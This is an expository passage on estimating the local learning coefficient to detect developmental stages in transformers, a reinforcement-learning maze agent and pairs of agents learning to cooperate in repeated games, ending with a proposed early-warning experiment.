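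Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, a program takes many small steps that combine the loss gradient, random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. It then compares the average loss at the points it visited with the loss at the start:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the loss restricts the sampling. If the program easily finds other points with low loss, the estimate is low.

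Unlike PCA on raw weights, the exact LLC does not depend on how the network is parameterized. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that Edmund Lau and colleagues proved it stays the same under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. The estimated LLC may change, because the estimator's pull towards the checkpoint uses distances between weights, which depend on the coordinates.

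The reason to expect the LLC to change in steps comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Among regions of parameter space, a Bayesian learner with n samples favours the one with the lowest value of:

n × loss + λ × log n

With little data, a Bayesian learner can favor a simple solution with a higher loss. As the number of samples n grows, the loss matters more, and the learner can switch quite suddenly to a more complex solution. If the complex solution's LLC is higher by 100 and its loss is lower by 0.1, the learner switches at about 9,100 samples. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so for real networks this account only provides predictions to test.

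### Hidden stages in transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers, a language model with about 3 million parameters and a model with about 50,000 that learned linear regression. They smoothed each LLC curve and treated the places where it levelled off as boundaries between stages, which gave five stages for each network. They looked for changes in what the networks could do only after setting these boundaries.

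The language model developed as follows:

| Stage ended at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which word fragments tend to follow each other |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short phrases and the use of position |
| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | The first part of a circuit for continuing repeated patterns |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | The second part of that circuit |
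| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The regression model is a better example of a change that the loss hardly shows. Over its third and fourth stages, the loss fell by only 0.12 while the LLC fell by 56. During this time, many weights in one part of the network shrank to zero, and the network became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

In the language model, the parts that later formed the pattern-repeating circuit also began to exchange information during the second stage, before the researchers could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. However, they found this early sign by examining the connections between particular parts, not by using the LLC, and they knew from earlier research what kind of circuit to look for. The equivalent in games would be to test directly whether an agent responds to cooperation.

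The LLC boundaries are less useful as warnings, because recognising a plateau in a smoothed curve requires checkpoints from both sides of it. The method therefore mainly dates changes after they happen. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other random seeds, but they did not establish that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. It replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average return and the agent's own. The agent was a simulated mouse, controlled by a network with 15 convolutional layers, that looked for cheese in a walled grid with 11 × 11 open squares. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in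 40% of training episodes and in a random square in the rest. There were only 14,520 possible situations, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

Most training runs with these settings passed through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a suitable route. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly level during each phase and fell quickly between them.

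The LLC rose in steps that matched the phases, averaging 28 in the first, 126 in the second and 329 in the third across 25 independently trained networks. The networks varied widely in the later phases, with standard deviations of 47 in the second and 85 in the third. In the last phase, the LLC slowly declined while the policy barely changed, so the network's representation of the same behaviour was apparently becoming simpler.

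This is good evidence that the LLC distinguishes stages in reinforcement learning, but weak evidence that it can predict them. The estimates rose as regret fell, not noticeably earlier, and stayed at about the same level throughout the first phase. Elliott and colleagues also identified the phases without the LLC, by measuring how far the policy was from each of the three patterns of movement. That is a simpler way to date the change when an agent's policy is easy to interpret.

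The researchers also varied how often the cheese was in the corner and how heavily the agent discounted later rewards, with 14 or 15 runs for each of 12 combinations. The agent stayed in the first phase longer when it discounted later rewards less, and in some settings it skipped the second phase. The stages between defection and cooperation are likely to vary with the settings too.

### Why two learners do not share one surface

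The mouse's objective stayed the same throughout training, but in a repeated game, the objective player 1 is optimizing changes every time player 2 learns.

One could hope to find some combined function that both players are climbing without knowing it. For two reactive naive learners, no such function exists. Suppose both start at (0.5, 0.5) with b = 1 and c = 0.5, and consider player 1's reciprocity and player 2's forgiveness:

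- Raising player 2's forgiveness changes player 1's gradient for reciprocity by −0.75 per unit, because a more forgiving co-player is less responsive.
- Raising player 1's reciprocity changes player 2's gradient for forgiveness by +0.75 per unit, because a more reciprocal co-player is more responsive.

If both players were climbing the same function, these two numbers would be equal. Different learning rates can't make them equal, because their signs are opposite. So no single surface has an LLC that describes the pair of players.

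Weis and colleagues deal with a similar difficulty in their definition of equilibrium. They treat the process that generates each agent's data as fixed and require that no agent could reduce its own loss by a small change. All the agents stop learning at this point, but they need not be minimising a shared objective.

An experimenter could instead estimate a separate LLC for each agent, with the co-player frozen at the same checkpoint, but the results would be hard to interpret. If player 2's responsiveness is exactly c/b, player 1 gets the same payoff whatever it does, so its surface is flat and its LLC is zero. Player 1's LLC would therefore drop as player 2 crossed this threshold, even if player 1 had not changed. To find out which agent caused a change, the experimenter would have to pair each agent's checkpoint with several of the other's.

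Freezing the co-player doesn't satisfy all the theory's assumptions either. The main theorem by Elliott and colleagues requires that no episode earns more than the best policy's average return from the same starting point. This condition fails when the co-player chooses at random. With b = 2 and c = 1, always defecting against a co-player that cooperates with probability 1/2 earns 1 per round on average, but it earns more in any match where the co-player happens to cooperate in over half the rounds.

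Mutual defection is a further problem because the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss. An agent that stores log-odds can approach always defecting but never reach it, since that would require infinite log-odds. Hoogland and colleagues got stable results when they applied their estimator away from exact minima, so it may still work in practice, but nobody has tested it on a pair of defecting agents.

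### Testing for early warning in learning pairs

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to studying phases in agents that learn together. It uses 50 random seeds and classifies conditions as stable or fragile by the agents' success rate and the steadiness of the errors in their value estimates. The cutoff for each measure is its 60th percentile, so roughly 40% of conditions count as high on each measure regardless of how the agents behave. The resulting map compares environments. It does not show when a change happens within a training run, and it does not use the agents' parameters.

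A direct test would start with small policies, because their payoff gradients show when the change happens. The experimenter would train many pairs, save frequent checkpoints, and record when both players' gradients turned towards cooperation and when their rewards rose. PCA and the LLC would be worth using on larger networks only if they also found the change in these simple cases.

Pairs that end in defection are just as important to the test, because a signal that comes before every move to cooperation is of little use if it also appears in most pairs that never cooperate. The experimenter should choose the warning rule on one set of runs and count its hits and false alarms on another.

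When learning involves chance, restarting training from saved checkpoints would date the change better than the reward curve does. The experimenter could continue training 100 times from each checkpoint with different random seeds and count how many pairs end up cooperating. If 5 of the 100 pairs cooperate from one checkpoint and 95 from the next, the outcome was largely settled between the two, even if the agents were still earning the rewards of mutual defection at both.
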